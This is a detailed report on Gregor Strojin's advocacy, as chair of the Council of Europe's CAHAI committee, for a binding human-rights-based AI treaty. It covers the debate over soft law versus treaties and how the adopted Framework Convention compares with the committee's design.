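# Gregor Strojin's public case for a binding, human-rights-based international treaty on AI

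## Who Gregor Strojin is and what his committee was asked to do

Gregor Strojin is a Slovenian lawyer who chaired the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) from 2019 to 2021. In the committee, European governments examined whether AI needed its own international legal framework. In talks and committee meetings during those years, Strojin argued that ethics guidelines were not enough and that states should agree on a general, legally binding AI treaty based on human rights. The treaty, as he presented it, would set common principles for every sector, and further texts, some binding and some not, would cover particular fields.

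Strojin made this case while chairing CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee. The committee worked to a written mandate and reached its conclusions collectively, so much of what he told audiences was the committee's text.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is an organisation of states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 47 members while CAHAI sat, and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in March 2022. Strojin (2021) put its members' combined population at more than 830 million in *AI Regulation*, the slides for his talk at the Bled eConference in Slovenia. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies in Strasbourg. The committee's presidency rotates every six months.

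The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though it is easily confused with the Council of the European Union, which is an EU institution. A country can preside over both councils at once, as Germany did at the end of 2020, according to an interview on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The Council of Europe's members include every EU country, as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Switzerland.

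The EU and the Council of Europe make law differently. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, applies directly in every EU country once the EU's legislators have passed it. The Council of Europe can't impose law this way. Governments negotiate its treaties, usually called "conventions", and the Committee of Ministers adopts them. Each state then decides whether to sign and ratify, and is bound only if it ratifies. This makes the treaties easier to avoid than EU law, but they can also apply more widely because many are open to countries outside Europe, such as the United States, which ratified the organisation's cybercrime convention in 2006.

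Strojin showed his audiences a slide of earlier conventions, four of which matter most here:

- The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) protects basic rights and freedoms. People who believe a state has violated them can, after trying the national courts, take it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.
- Convention 108 (1981) protects individuals when others process their personal data automatically. "108+" is its modernised version.
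- The Oviedo Convention (1997) applies human rights and human dignity to biology and medicine.
- The Budapest Convention (2001) commits states to outlaw certain computer crimes and to help one another investigate them.

He added a less obvious one, the 1964 convention behind the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets common quality standards for medicines.

The slide's argument was that the Council of Europe had met new technologies with binding treaties before. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then its Secretary General, made the same point when she wrote that the organisation had often pioneered standards that became "global benchmarks". Idil Kula, who attended a German-hosted conference in January 2021, wrote in Istanbul Bilgi University's *Report on the Presidency of Germany CoE's Online Event* (2021) that speakers there praised the Budapest Convention and Convention 108 for the broad range of countries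 that had ratified them. The argument from the Oviedo Convention was that states had managed to prohibit human cloning and designer babies without first settling thorough definitions, so a treaty on AI need not wait until everyone agrees what AI is.

These treaties are uneven precedents. All the member states are parties to the human rights convention, which is the only one of the treaties that gives individuals a court to complain to. Germany and the United Kingdom had not signed the Oviedo Convention when Strojin put it on his slide, 24 years after it opened for signature. The list is good evidence that the Council of Europe can produce binding rules in technical fields, but weaker evidence that the states that matter most will accept them.

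### From the courts to the chair

Strojin came to AI through his work in the justice system. According to a biography that the US-based Center for AI and Digital Policy published for a webinar with him (CAIDP, 2021), he had worked mainly with the Supreme Court of Slovenia since 2002, on projects that combined technology, information and law. He also served as state secretary at the Slovenian Ministry of Justice, a senior post below the minister. In 2021, CAHAI's last year, he was an adviser to the Supreme Court's president.

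He was also a member of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body unrelated to the EU's European Commission. In December 2018 CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter on the use of AI in judicial systems. Strojin worked on it, according to his biography in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a conference volume edited by Sancin, Kovič Dine and colleagues (2024). The charter is soft law, a set of non-binding principles for courts and those who build tools for them. Less than a year after its adoption, Strojin was chairing the committee through which he would argue that soft law was insufficient.

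There is no sign that he regretted the charter. He linked to it in his Bled slides, next to the Council of Europe's other work on AI, and the scheme he presented there left room for non-binding texts in particular sectors, which could include the courts. He did know from experience how guidelines are drafted.

When a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over from CAHAI in 2022 to negotiate the treaty, Strojin became a vice-chair. He was also involved in developing the EU's AI Act. By June 2024 he was a partner at Deloitte Legal in Slovenia, heading its Central European centre for AI regulation. A lawyer who advises companies on compliance has a commercial interest in regulation, but Strojin gave the talks making his case for the treaty before he took that job.

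### What the committee had to do

The Committee of Ministers adopted CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019. It told CAHAI to "examine the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for developing, designing and applying AI, based on the Council of Europe's standards and on broad consultation. CAHAI also had to take account of existing treaties and other international organisations' work, and to consider gender, social cohesion and the rights of people with disabilities.

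The ministers had not specified whether the "legal framework" should be a treaty, a set of recommendations or some mixture. CAHAI's task was to study the options, and it had no power to negotiate any of them. At its first plenary meeting, in Strasbourg on 18–20 November 2019, one agenda item read "From soft law and ethical principles to a binding legal framework?" The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) records that delegations needed to think further about which framework would suit best. They ordered surveys of existing binding and non-binding texts and of AI's risks and opportunities as the starting point for the work.

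At the same meeting the committee elected Strojin as chair for one year, renewable once, with Peggy Valcke, a law professor from Belgium, as vice-chair. The members were government representatives, including Russia's. The United States, Mexico and the Holy See took part as observer states. Civil society groups and internet companies also addressed the meeting.

CAHAI divided its work among three groups, which Strojin showed on a roadmap at Bled. The policy development group examined policy responses, the legal frameworks group worked on the elements of a legal instrument, and the consultations and outreach group dealt with outside opinion. The split between policy and law was never very strict. In January 2021 the legal group took on the rights and obligations in the study's seventh chapter, while the policy group took on topics the study had covered thinly and set up teams on impact assessment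 and on AI in the public sector. In the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021), the secretariat reminded members that the two groups were to produce a single final paper.

The committee had a two-year timetable. Its second plenary was planned for March 2020 but took place that July. In December 2020 the third plenary unanimously adopted the feasibility study, which found gaps in existing law and recommended combining binding and non-binding instruments. CAIDP's *CAHAI Approves Feasibility Study for AI Legal Standards* noted that CAHAI also published a volume on AI regulation around the world and held a public panel that week. A public consultation followed in 2021.

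The key political decision came on 21 May 2021, when the Committee of Ministers, meeting in Hamburg, gave priority to work on a legal framework, "possibly" in the form of a binding transversal instrument, meaning one that applies across all sectors. CAHAI held its fifth plenary in early July and scheduled its last for 30 November to 2 December 2021, when it was to finish a paper on the possible elements of such an instrument and send it to the ministers.

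Opening a meeting of the legal frameworks group in September 2021, Strojin reminded members that they were not drafting or negotiating anything, and that their paper could be no more than a "grocery list" for whoever came next. The secretariat's summary in the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) puts the phrase in quotation marks. CAI then drafted the treaty, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024.

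### His talks and interviews

Strojin began speaking publicly about the committee's work before its first meeting. In October 2019 he took part in a side-event at the United Nations General Assembly with Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the information society.

His most prominent platform was the online conference "Human Rights in the Era of AI" on 20 January 2021. Germany held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers at the time and had made AI standards one of its priorities, according to ERIAC's *Germany takes over the Presidency of the Committee of Ministers* (2020). The Council of Europe's programme, *Conference "Human Rights in the Era of AI"*, gave him twenty minutes to present CAHAI's interim results and the prospects for a legal framework. Accounts of the talk give little detail. The Council of Europe's notice, *Human Rights in the Era of AI* (2021),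 records that he presented the study's conclusions, and Kula mentions the presentation in half a sentence before turning to the panels.

After the CAIDP webinar, a live question-and-answer session on 2 June 2021, Strojin spoke at Bled on 28 June under the title "AI Regulation: Emerging binding legal instruments". On 20 July he chaired the international panel at a conference of the Slovenian Ministry of Justice, held during Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU. Officials from the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and UNESCO sat on the panel. The panel was meant to compare the organisations' approaches and encourage cooperation, according to the ministry's *At the virtual conference held by the Ministry of Justice* (2021). Strojin's slides from that day are in the ministry's collection of lectures.

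His opening remarks to CAHAI's working groups are available as secretariat summaries, and many are procedural. In October 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), he called the draft feasibility study an excellent basis for discussion. In January 2021 he told the policy group that CAHAI would prepare elements for both binding and non-binding instruments.

The Council of Europe also filmed short clips of Strojin. Its *Videos* page gives only titles, without transcripts, for clips on the second plenary, cooperation with other organisations and the committee's future work. A listing on a video aggregator, *ad hoc committee on artificial intelligence (cahai) of the council of europe*, shows that his comments on the feasibility study last 59 seconds and the longest interview just under five minutes.

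1848's *Gregor Strojin and Peggy Valcke*, a surviving copy of a profile whose original publisher remains unidentified, treats Strojin as a public figure in his own right. It ranks him and Valcke jointly as "Visionary No. 4" and opens with Western anxiety about AI in the hands of authoritarian states. The profile is better evidence of his reputation than of his views.

### How far the words are his own

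The Bled slides are the fullest statement of the case under Strojin's name, but he wrote little of them. He took the mandate slide from the terms of reference, and the list of values and the example on human dignity from the feasibility study's seventh chapter. Two slides on the "appropriate legal framework" contain the core of the argument for a treaty. They reproduce the study's prose so closely that one sentence still refers to the principles "identified in this feasibility study". Three weeks later he reused most of the deck, as the Slovenian Ministry of Justice's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows, so the July slides add little independent evidence of what he thought.

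He did choose the title, what to include and the order. He could have given the Bled talk a neutral title about CAHAI's progress, but he used the phrase "binding legal instruments" instead. He already had backing for this from the Hamburg decision five weeks earlier. Before that, in January, Germany had supported a binding horizontal framework, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI's work in progress*. The treaty precedents were also widely known in Strasbourg.

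The secretariat's summaries are condensed, third-person accounts of his remarks, written by officials who were recording decisions. They are reliable for the general sense of what he said but, apart from the occasional quoted phrase, poor evidence for his exact wording. A chair opening a meeting also speaks with the aim of keeping 47 governments involved, which discourages personal opinion.

Strojin shared authorship of the argument with his committee, but he was more than a spokesman for it. He argued the same case for months to academics and policy specialists as well as officials, and then helped lead the negotiations that followed from it.

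Strojin comes closest to speaking for himself in a short abstract he wrote for a conference in Ljubljana in June 2024, which Sancin and colleagues published. He still introduced himself as CAI's vice-chair, but he was looking back and had no committee text to present. He described both the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act as products of a human-rights approach, and added that "various strategic interests" had influenced them during the negotiations, a more pointed remark than any in the 2021 slides.

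## Why he held that ethics guidelines were not enough

Strojin made his argument against relying on guidelines on one slide of his Bled talk, headed "No legal vacuum, but …". He wrote that the law has substantive and procedural gaps, that protection is uneven, that uncertainty affects how people develop and implement AI, and that the "soft law approach has major limitations". He did not explain these points on the slide, but referred his audience to chapters 3 and 5 of the feasibility study.

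Most of the slide condenses committee text, but the remark about soft law is blunter than its source. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI wrote that guidelines "can be limited in their effectiveness", so the blunter wording may be Strojin's own.

### What existing law covers and where it stops

The slide's heading is a substantial concession, since existing treaties already apply to AI in several ways. Human rights treaties apply whatever technology a state uses, so an authority that discriminates breaks the same rule whether or not it uses an algorithm. Convention 108 covers AI systems that process personal data, and the Budapest Convention covers computer crimes committed with AI.

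CAHAI complained that states had written the existing rules before AI was in wide use. It had no case law to show how well those rules would work for AI. In December 2020, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI, and the committee knew of none pending.

Chapter 3 of the Council of Europe study explains why AI might strain older rules. A system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if an authority applies it to millions. Even a system's developers may be unable to trace how it reached a result, and when many companies are involved, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Systems that learn from their own past decisions can also entrench a bias that nobody notices.

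Discrimination law is the clearest example of a gap. It typically protects people on listed grounds, such as gender or ethnicity. An AI pricing system might create customer groups that match none of those grounds and always charge one of them more. CAHAI took this example from earlier Council of Europe research by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. The gap is substantive because no rule forbids the treatment, however unfair it is. There is also a procedural gap, because even where the law does forbid the treatment, customers who can't see how the system works are unlikely to discover the discrimination, let alone prove it in court.

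The committee found a similar gap in Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That right may not apply if an official merely glances at the machine's recommendation before approving it.

Protection is uneven because judges have many overlapping texts to work from and little guidance on applying them to AI. Some judges might read the right to a fair trial as including a right to inspect and challenge AI-generated evidence, while others might not, so two defendants with the same treaty right would have different protection. National legislatures had done little to settle such questions. When CAHAI surveyed governments, thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted laws on specific AI systems, for example on testing self-driving cars.

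The point about uncertainty concerns business more than rights. CAHAI argued that developers who don't know which rules apply may hold back useful products, and that a lack of common norms may hamper cross-border trade. It cited an EU agency's finding that people who develop and use AI are often unsure whether existing laws cover them, but gave no figures for lost investment or trade. This is the least well supported of the four points, though it was probably useful for persuading governments that worried about innovation.

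### What CAHAI knew about guidelines

In 2019, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General told CAHAI's first meeting that the number of ethical charters on AI worldwide had grown from four or five in 2006 to nearly two hundred. The speech, published as the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee*, called for the organisation to "look beyond charters". The increase shows that many bodies wanted rules for AI, but not that the charters had failed, and the speech left open whether self-regulation might be enough for some uses.

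Better evidence came from *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a review that Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2020), bioethicists at ETH Zurich, wrote for CAHAI. In February 2020 they searched four existing collections, the websites of 45 leading AI companies and the wider web. They kept documents in any of seven languages that set out principles or commitments on AI for private companies, and left out anything from an intergovernmental organisation. That rule excluded the OECD's principles and, presumably, the judicial charter that Strojin had worked on.

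They ended up with 116 documents. Government agencies had issued 39 of them, companies and their alliances 36, academic and research bodies 28, and non-governmental organisations 13. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented on its own.

The documents shared broad themes. Transparency appeared in 101 of the 116, justice and fairness in 97, avoiding harm in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74, but no principle appeared in all of them. Human dignity, which comes first in the feasibility study's list of principles, appeared in only 20, and just over half called for respecting human rights.

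The agreement did not extend to practice. Companies tended to treat transparency as the technical problem of making a system's outputs explainable, while public bodies such as data protection authorities stressed audits. Some aims also conflicted. For instance, larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them can weaken people's control over their data. Ienca and Vayena concluded that soft law was useful for steering AI but should not replace mandatory rules, and warned that companies might promote self-regulation to avoid such rules.

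The review is good evidence that guidelines give unclear instructions, but it does not show whether anyone follows them, because Ienca and Vayena studied documents, not conduct. Their findings also pose a problem for supporters of a treaty. Ienca and Vayena expected binding rules to run into the same disagreements, since governments negotiating a duty of transparency must either agree on what it means or leave it as vague as the guidelines did.

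CAHAI's doubts, which Strojin repeated, had become common in Strasbourg. In October 2020, two months before CAHAI adopted the study, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly warned that soft law and self-regulation had "proven so far not sufficient", as CAIDP reported.

### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of Arizona State University, who were not keen on leaving companies alone, made the best-documented defence of soft law in those years. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already written that existing AI guidelines "suffer from major limitations", which is close to the wording on Strojin's slide. He thought the guidelines were too general to measure compliance against, and expected the "good guys" to comply and the "bad guys" not to.

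He argued that nothing else would arrive in time, because technology moves faster than legislation, a difficulty that Marchant and others call the "pacing problem". He had seen it with nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council interview *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), he recalled a meeting some fifteen years earlier at which US agencies told him they would need about a decade to agree on definitions and measurement methods before they could regulate. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, he added in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). An organisation can adopt a code of conduct quickly and revise it if it turns out to be wrong.

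CAHAI's history supports his point about speed. Four and a half years passed between the committee's first meeting and the treaty's adoption, and ratification takes additional time.

Soft law is also easy to use across borders, because a company can follow a technical standard wherever it operates without waiting for governments to ratify it. Gutierrez and Marchant argued in *Soft law 2.0* that this makes soft law especially useful internationally, where legislation is harder to achieve.

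Their third argument is that soft law can harden, so that ignoring non-binding rules has consequences. Once an industry has widely accepted a set of principles, a court may hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring them. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that don't comply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceptive business practices if it publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it. Marchant's favourite example was stem-cell research, where leading journals reject work by scientists who have not followed the field's guidelines.

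Guidelines can also prepare the way for legislation. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a survey of AI regulation around the world, describes soft law as the dominant approach at first, with binding laws now alongside it. This order fits Marchant's account but doesn't prove that the guidelines produced the laws.

In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant reported on a database of soft law programmes for AI, meaning those that set expectations governments could not directly enforce. They included every programme they could find from before the end of 2019 and coded each for up to 107 variables and themes. The earliest of the 634 programmes dated from 2001, but about 90 per cent dated from 2017 to 2019. Just over half were recommendations and strategies, and a quarter were statements of principle.

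Public bodies had created 36 per cent of the programmes overall and just over half of those in Europe. Marchant cited this in reply to European critics who, he felt, equated soft law with industry self-regulation. The correction is fair and applies to the Council of Europe, which has issued many recommendations and guidelines of its own.

The enforcement figures help their case much less, because only 31 per cent of the programmes publicly disclosed any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even internal measures such as staff training or a committee could count, as well as checks by outsiders. Some programmes may have had mechanisms that they didn't publish, and the search favoured documents in English. Still, this is the largest collection of AI soft law, compiled by two scholars who defended soft law, and it supports Strojin's claim about "major limitations" better than any evidence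 CAHAI had. The finding also makes the scholars' work hard to dismiss as partisan, even though Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclosed that the Charles Koch Foundation, which is associated with opposition to regulation, funded the project behind their journal issue on the subject.

Marchant and Gutierrez wanted to repair soft law by building incentives and enforcement into each programme from the start. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) called soft law's reliance on aligned incentives its "most cited weakness". Marchant admitted that AI was a hard case, because some guidelines ask companies to give up profit, for example by not manipulating their users. CAHAI similarly thought soft law most useful where the parties' interests were aligned and there was no substantive risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The two sides therefore disagreed less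 about what guidelines can do than about whether a binding alternative could come soon enough to matter.

### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2021, neither side had much evidence on whether AI companies honour voluntary commitments. Companies made eight such commitments to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model and that a thief could copy, was 17 per cent.

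The results give Strojin's position considerable support. The White House had set up no way of monitoring the commitments or informing the public about them, and their wording was often too vague to make clear what a company had to do. Ienca and Vayena, and Marchant himself, had found the same faults in earlier guidelines.

The results also give some support to defenders of soft law. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, each scored at least 60 per cent. These companies are among the most closely watched in the industry, so their scores fit the theory that concern for reputation can partly take the place of enforcement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also offers recommendations for designing better voluntary commitments, and notes that a 2024 set on image-based sexual abuse had adopted some of these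 recommendations.

The scores are limited evidence because they measure disclosure, and a company might have sound reasons for not disclosing how it guards its models. There is also no comparison group, so nobody can say how the same companies would have scored under a binding law.

Companies have at least been quick to act voluntarily. In 2023 METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a company's written plan for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. A company piloted the first one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. The count is evidence that companies will write such policies without a law, but it doesn't show that they will follow them.

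### From gaps in the law to a treaty

Even if Strojin was right about guidelines, it doesn't follow that states needed a treaty. In the pricing example, one remedy that CAHAI cited was a general ban on discrimination that people could invoke in their national courts, and any parliament could pass one on its own. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* also lists other international options from the study, including adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights and updating the Budapest Convention or Convention 108+.

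National laws can't so easily fix uneven protection. A country can regulate AI systems within its borders, but it has little influence over rules elsewhere, and CAHAI noted that small countries depend heavily on their neighbours' regulation. Common rules would also remove the objection that regulating alone puts a state's own companies at a disadvantage. The case for acting internationally therefore rests mostly on uneven protection, which Strojin's slide covers in three words.

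A treaty evens out protection only among the states that join it. CAHAI acknowledged in a footnote that a binding instrument would need enough ratifications to create a level playing field. Its own example, the updated Convention 108+, had still not entered into force more than two years after its adoption. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, made a similar point about the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the United States, Canada and Australia had not ratified. They also objected that treaties bind states but not companies. CAHAI answered that states must make companies respect human rights through national law. A treaty therefore depends on the same parliaments whose inaction helped to justify it.

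The harder objection is that a treaty could also be too vague. States join broad treaties more readily than detailed ones, and Johnson and Bowman warned that treaties which begin with general principles can become "shallow regimes" if influential members later resist stronger commitments. They saw the UN's climate convention as a mixed success for this reason, though they thought the World Health Organization's tobacco convention had worked well. CAHAI had complained that existing rights were too general to apply easily to AI. A treaty that required states to respect human dignity when using AI would add little to those rights or to the guidelines.

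CAHAI replied in the study that broad rights were not a problem in themselves, provided that states spelled out what those rights required in the case of AI. The right to a fair trial could become a right to see and challenge AI-based evidence. The ban on discrimination could become a duty on developers to look for unfair bias and reduce it throughout a system's life. Accordingly, in the committee text that Strojin presented at Bled, the binding instrument would include "more granular provisions" and the legal framework would have "appropriate follow-up mechanisms". The same slides included a warning against making the instrument "overly prescriptive", but no test for telling useful detail from too much.

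Even a vague treaty would differ from a guideline, because a government that has ratified it can't simply drop it when it becomes inconvenient and may have to explain its conduct to the other parties. How much this matters depends on who checks compliance and what they can do about a breach. The European Convention on Human Rights is also broadly worded, but a court decides what its words mean.

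## What kind of treaty he argued for, and what was adopted

At Bled, Strojin presented a legal framework in two layers. The first was a binding instrument, "a convention or framework convention", that would set common principles for AI in every sector. The second was a set of further Council of Europe instruments, some of them possibly binding, for particular sectors. Strojin described the design in the feasibility study's words, so the reasons given below are mostly the committee's.

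### The reasons for the design

A general treaty would gather principles scattered across many existing texts and adapt them to AI. At the legal frameworks group's first meeting, in February 2021, some delegations asked for a traditional convention that could give certain matters a solid legal basis, according to the Council of Europe's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021). The group also heard that the many non-binding texts already covering AI in particular sectors were less effective in practice.

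The treaty would take a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. A treaty for every sector needs an approach like this because it has to cover both spam filters and software that helps judges set sentences.

The slides gave two reasons for not making the treaty "overly prescriptive": detailed rules might soon be out of date, and they might hold back useful innovation. The first reason applies more strongly to a treaty than to a national law, because many governments must agree to any amendment.

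Sectoral instruments would supply the detail that the general treaty left out. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, made a good case for them in its response to CAHAI's 2021 public consultation. It argued that, because AI has so many uses, some areas need audits and stronger duties to explain decisions, while others already have adequate laws and are less urgent.

The committee expected the combination to help companies too. Those that wanted to regulate themselves would have legal guidance, and common norms would make AI products from abroad easier to trust. The treaty was therefore meant to support voluntary measures as well as make up for their limits.

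The Committee of Ministers gave priority to this work on 21 May 2021, but in cautious terms. The Council of Europe director Jan Kleijssen recalled that September that the work was to focus on "a possible legal framework", which might "possibly" be binding and transversal. In October the secretariat was still telling CAHAI's policy group that the ministers would choose between a transversal and a sectoral approach, according to the Council of Europe's report of that meeting. The legal group was drafting elements for a binding treaty, but had noted in February that they could be adapted to soft law if the ministers preferred.

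### From human dignity to a notice about machines

Strojin's Bled slides listed nine sets of values, rights and principles but worked through only one, human dignity, the idea that every person deserves respect simply for being human. That idea is too abstract to guide someone designing a chatbot.

The slide listed more practical rights based on human dignity. People would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system rather than a person, particularly where confusion could affect their dignity. They could also refuse to deal with an AI system if the interaction might harm their dignity.

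States would have matching duties to require anyone who deploys an AI system to tell people about it whenever confusion might arise, and to reserve for humans any task that could violate human dignity if a machine did it.

The slide didn't include the argument needed to get from dignity to disclosure. In its guide to the consultation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021), a civil society group based in the Netherlands, held that dignity itself entails a right to know. It also made the practical argument that people can't seek a remedy for an AI system's decision unless they know that the system made one. CAHAI's policy group also considered both rights particularly important in its paper on the public sector, but it limited the right to reach a human to cases that might have serious consequences for the user.

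The treaty keeps the right to know in a weaker form. Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy but does not mention disclosure. Under Article 15, on procedural safeguards, each state "shall seek to ensure" that people are notified when they are interacting with an AI system, "as appropriate for the context". The committee text that Strojin presented would have made states require this notice wherever confusion was possible. The treaty only requires them to try to ensure it, and gives them wide discretion over which contexts call for it. It includes no express right to refuse to deal with a machine and reserves no tasks for humans.

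ECNL had more success on remedies. Under Article 14, people whose human rights an AI system may significantly affect should be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. States have to provide this only in ways consistent with their own legal systems.

### The "grocery list"

Much of the treaty's design was still open when Strojin made his "grocery list" remark to the legal frameworks group in September 2021. According to the secretariat's summary, published by the Council of Europe, he also praised the group's paper as a checklist that would be extremely valuable to the experts who would start drafting in 2022, if the ministers decided to go ahead.

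He had practical reasons to insist that members were only compiling a list. The group had only one more meeting after that one. It had been using "model provisions" to illustrate how the elements might work together in a treaty, and members could easily have begun bargaining over their wording. Kleijssen warned them at the same meeting not to get bogged down in "premature negotiations of details".

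The approach helped the committee finish on time, but it also encouraged members to put off hard questions. In the draft, a committee of the treaty's parties would "oversee" the treaty. The group changed this to "support" because nobody had yet settled what form or powers that committee would have. It also decided that states should "designate" national supervisory authorities, not establish them, since suitable bodies might already exist.

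In October some delegations wanted each country to define the elements of an impact assessment for itself, but the majority rejected this. The policy group then unanimously approved its chapters on impact assessment and the public sector, but Russia told the secretariat after the meeting that it could support neither.

### Disputes over the design

CAHAI's consultation opened on 30 March 2021 and drew 260 submissions, 234 of them from Europe, according to ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021). The responses are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion. ECNL's guide gave other civil society groups model answers, so agreement among those groups may partly reflect the guide.

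Governments disagreed over whether the treaty should set rules for all AI or only for risky uses. In February several members wanted to concentrate on high-risk applications, which would spare harmless products and put effort where people could be badly hurt. By September several members were arguing that every AI application carries some risk, even if it is low. CDT Europe had given an example that supports them. A music app's recommendations may look harmless, but the app becomes high-risk if it starts analysing users' speech to detect their emotions or gender, a change that a fixed list of risky products would miss.

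The group agreed on minimum safeguards for every AI application and specific provisions for high-risk ones. Yet the report of the same meeting records an agreement to cover only applications that pose a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty is closer to the second position. It covers activities with "the potential to interfere" with those values, a threshold low enough to include the music app, and requires states to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

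Bans were harder to agree on. ECNL wanted to outlaw facial recognition and other indiscriminate biometric surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons and risk assessment tools in criminal justice. It regarded mass surveillance as fundamentally incompatible with human rights, even with better accuracy or oversight. CDT Europe more cautiously suggested considering a moratorium on police facial recognition until there were robust safeguards. It also pointed out that the Russian authorities were using the technology to identify and arrest people at protests. Russia was a member state and had a say in CAHAI's proposals.

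In February, before the consultation opened, some delegations had argued that any "red lines" should depend on the circumstances and that restrictions should be necessary and proportionate. *Council of Europe Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), the consultation response from the British human rights group Global Partners Digital, lends some support to this view. It stresses that the same technology can protect rights in one setting and threaten them in another, but also says there should be ways to restrict applications whose risks cannot be sufficiently reduced.

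In September the legal group decided that its paper should give criteria for bans rather than name particular systems. It also wanted softer wording for research than for applications in use. Article 16 of the treaty is even weaker. The treaty bans nothing itself and only requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

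On liability, some members wanted to reverse the burden of proof in civil cases, so that a company would have to show that its AI system had not wrongfully caused the harm. This would help people who cannot see how a system works. ECNL wanted compensation for victims, and penalties for companies that failed to check their systems' effects on human rights. CDT Europe proposed holding the human decision-maker responsible when a system only supports a decision, and the people who chose to deploy the system responsible when it acts on its own.

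Other members opposed reversing the burden of proof, but the secretariat did not record their reasons. Global Partners Digital gave a plausible one when it warned that the threat of liability should not "stifle the development of AI". It thought a new regime should be proportionate and fill only the gaps in data protection and discrimination law. The group considered it too early to decide and kept the wording open. The treaty requires accountability and access to remedies, but leaves the rules on liability to national law.

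A fear of over-regulation lay behind these disputes. Kleijssen stressed in September that the group should avoid it. At the German conference in January 2021, where Strojin presented the feasibility study, speakers had discussed the danger that strict, detailed rules would drive developers abroad. In her report for Istanbul Bilgi University, Kula called this "innovation migration" and thought it avoidable. The more countries join a treaty, the weaker the argument about relocation becomes, because developers have fewer places to go. Neither the three civil society responses nor the officials who raised the point offered figures on it.

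### How the treaty compares with the design

CAI negotiated the treaty over two years and ten plenary meetings, a process its co-secretary, Louise Riondel, described in the volume edited by Sancin and colleagues. The 46 member states negotiated with the EU, five observer states, including the United States and Japan, and six other countries, such as Australia and Uruguay. Sixty-eight organisations from civil society, academia and industry took part as observers. The negotiators unanimously agreed on the text on 14 March 2024. Global Partners Digital had warned in 2021 that countries outside the Council of Europe might develop rival frameworks if they had little say in this one. Including such countries in the negotiations partly addressed that concern.

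The treaty is binding, as Strojin argued it should be, and follows much of the general design he proposed. It sets principles for all sectors, such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. It also takes a risk-based approach that covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports. The negotiators chose a framework convention, one of the two forms mentioned on his slides. Many of its articles call for states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its existing laws sufficient may not need to pass new ones.

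The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticised this generality in March 2024, just before the final round of talks. It warned that the broad and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently, and called the draft a missed opportunity. The criticism is serious because reducing uneven protection was one of the main reasons for having a treaty.

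The treaty departs furthest from its supporters' hopes in how it treats private companies. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows how the first declarations differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine has chosen other measures without specifying them, and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

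ECNL had wanted states to make companies carry out human rights checks, arguing that private firms design and develop most AI systems. At the January 2021 conference, Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, had named transparency and companies' compliance with human rights standards as the most important areas for action. By her standard, a treaty that lets governments choose how to deal with most companies has a large weakness. The Council of Europe said governments needed this choice because legal systems differ around the world. Those differences explain why states might need different methods, but not why the "other measures" should be so loosely defined.

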